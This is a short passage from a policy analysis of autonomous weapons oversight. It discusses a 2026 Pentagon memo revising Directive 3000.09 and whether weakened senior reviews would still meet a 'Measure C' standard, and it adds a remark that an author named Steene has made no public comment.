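The American example of senior oversight may change too. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum ordering an update of Directive 3000.09 also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. If the Pentagon weakened the senior reviews, it could still claim to follow Measure C, which lets each state decide what oversight is effective and appropriate.

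Steene is not known to have commented publicly on any of these changes. Articles of War lists the article with Jenks as his only contribution, and he has no publicly known talks or panel appearances after November 2023.
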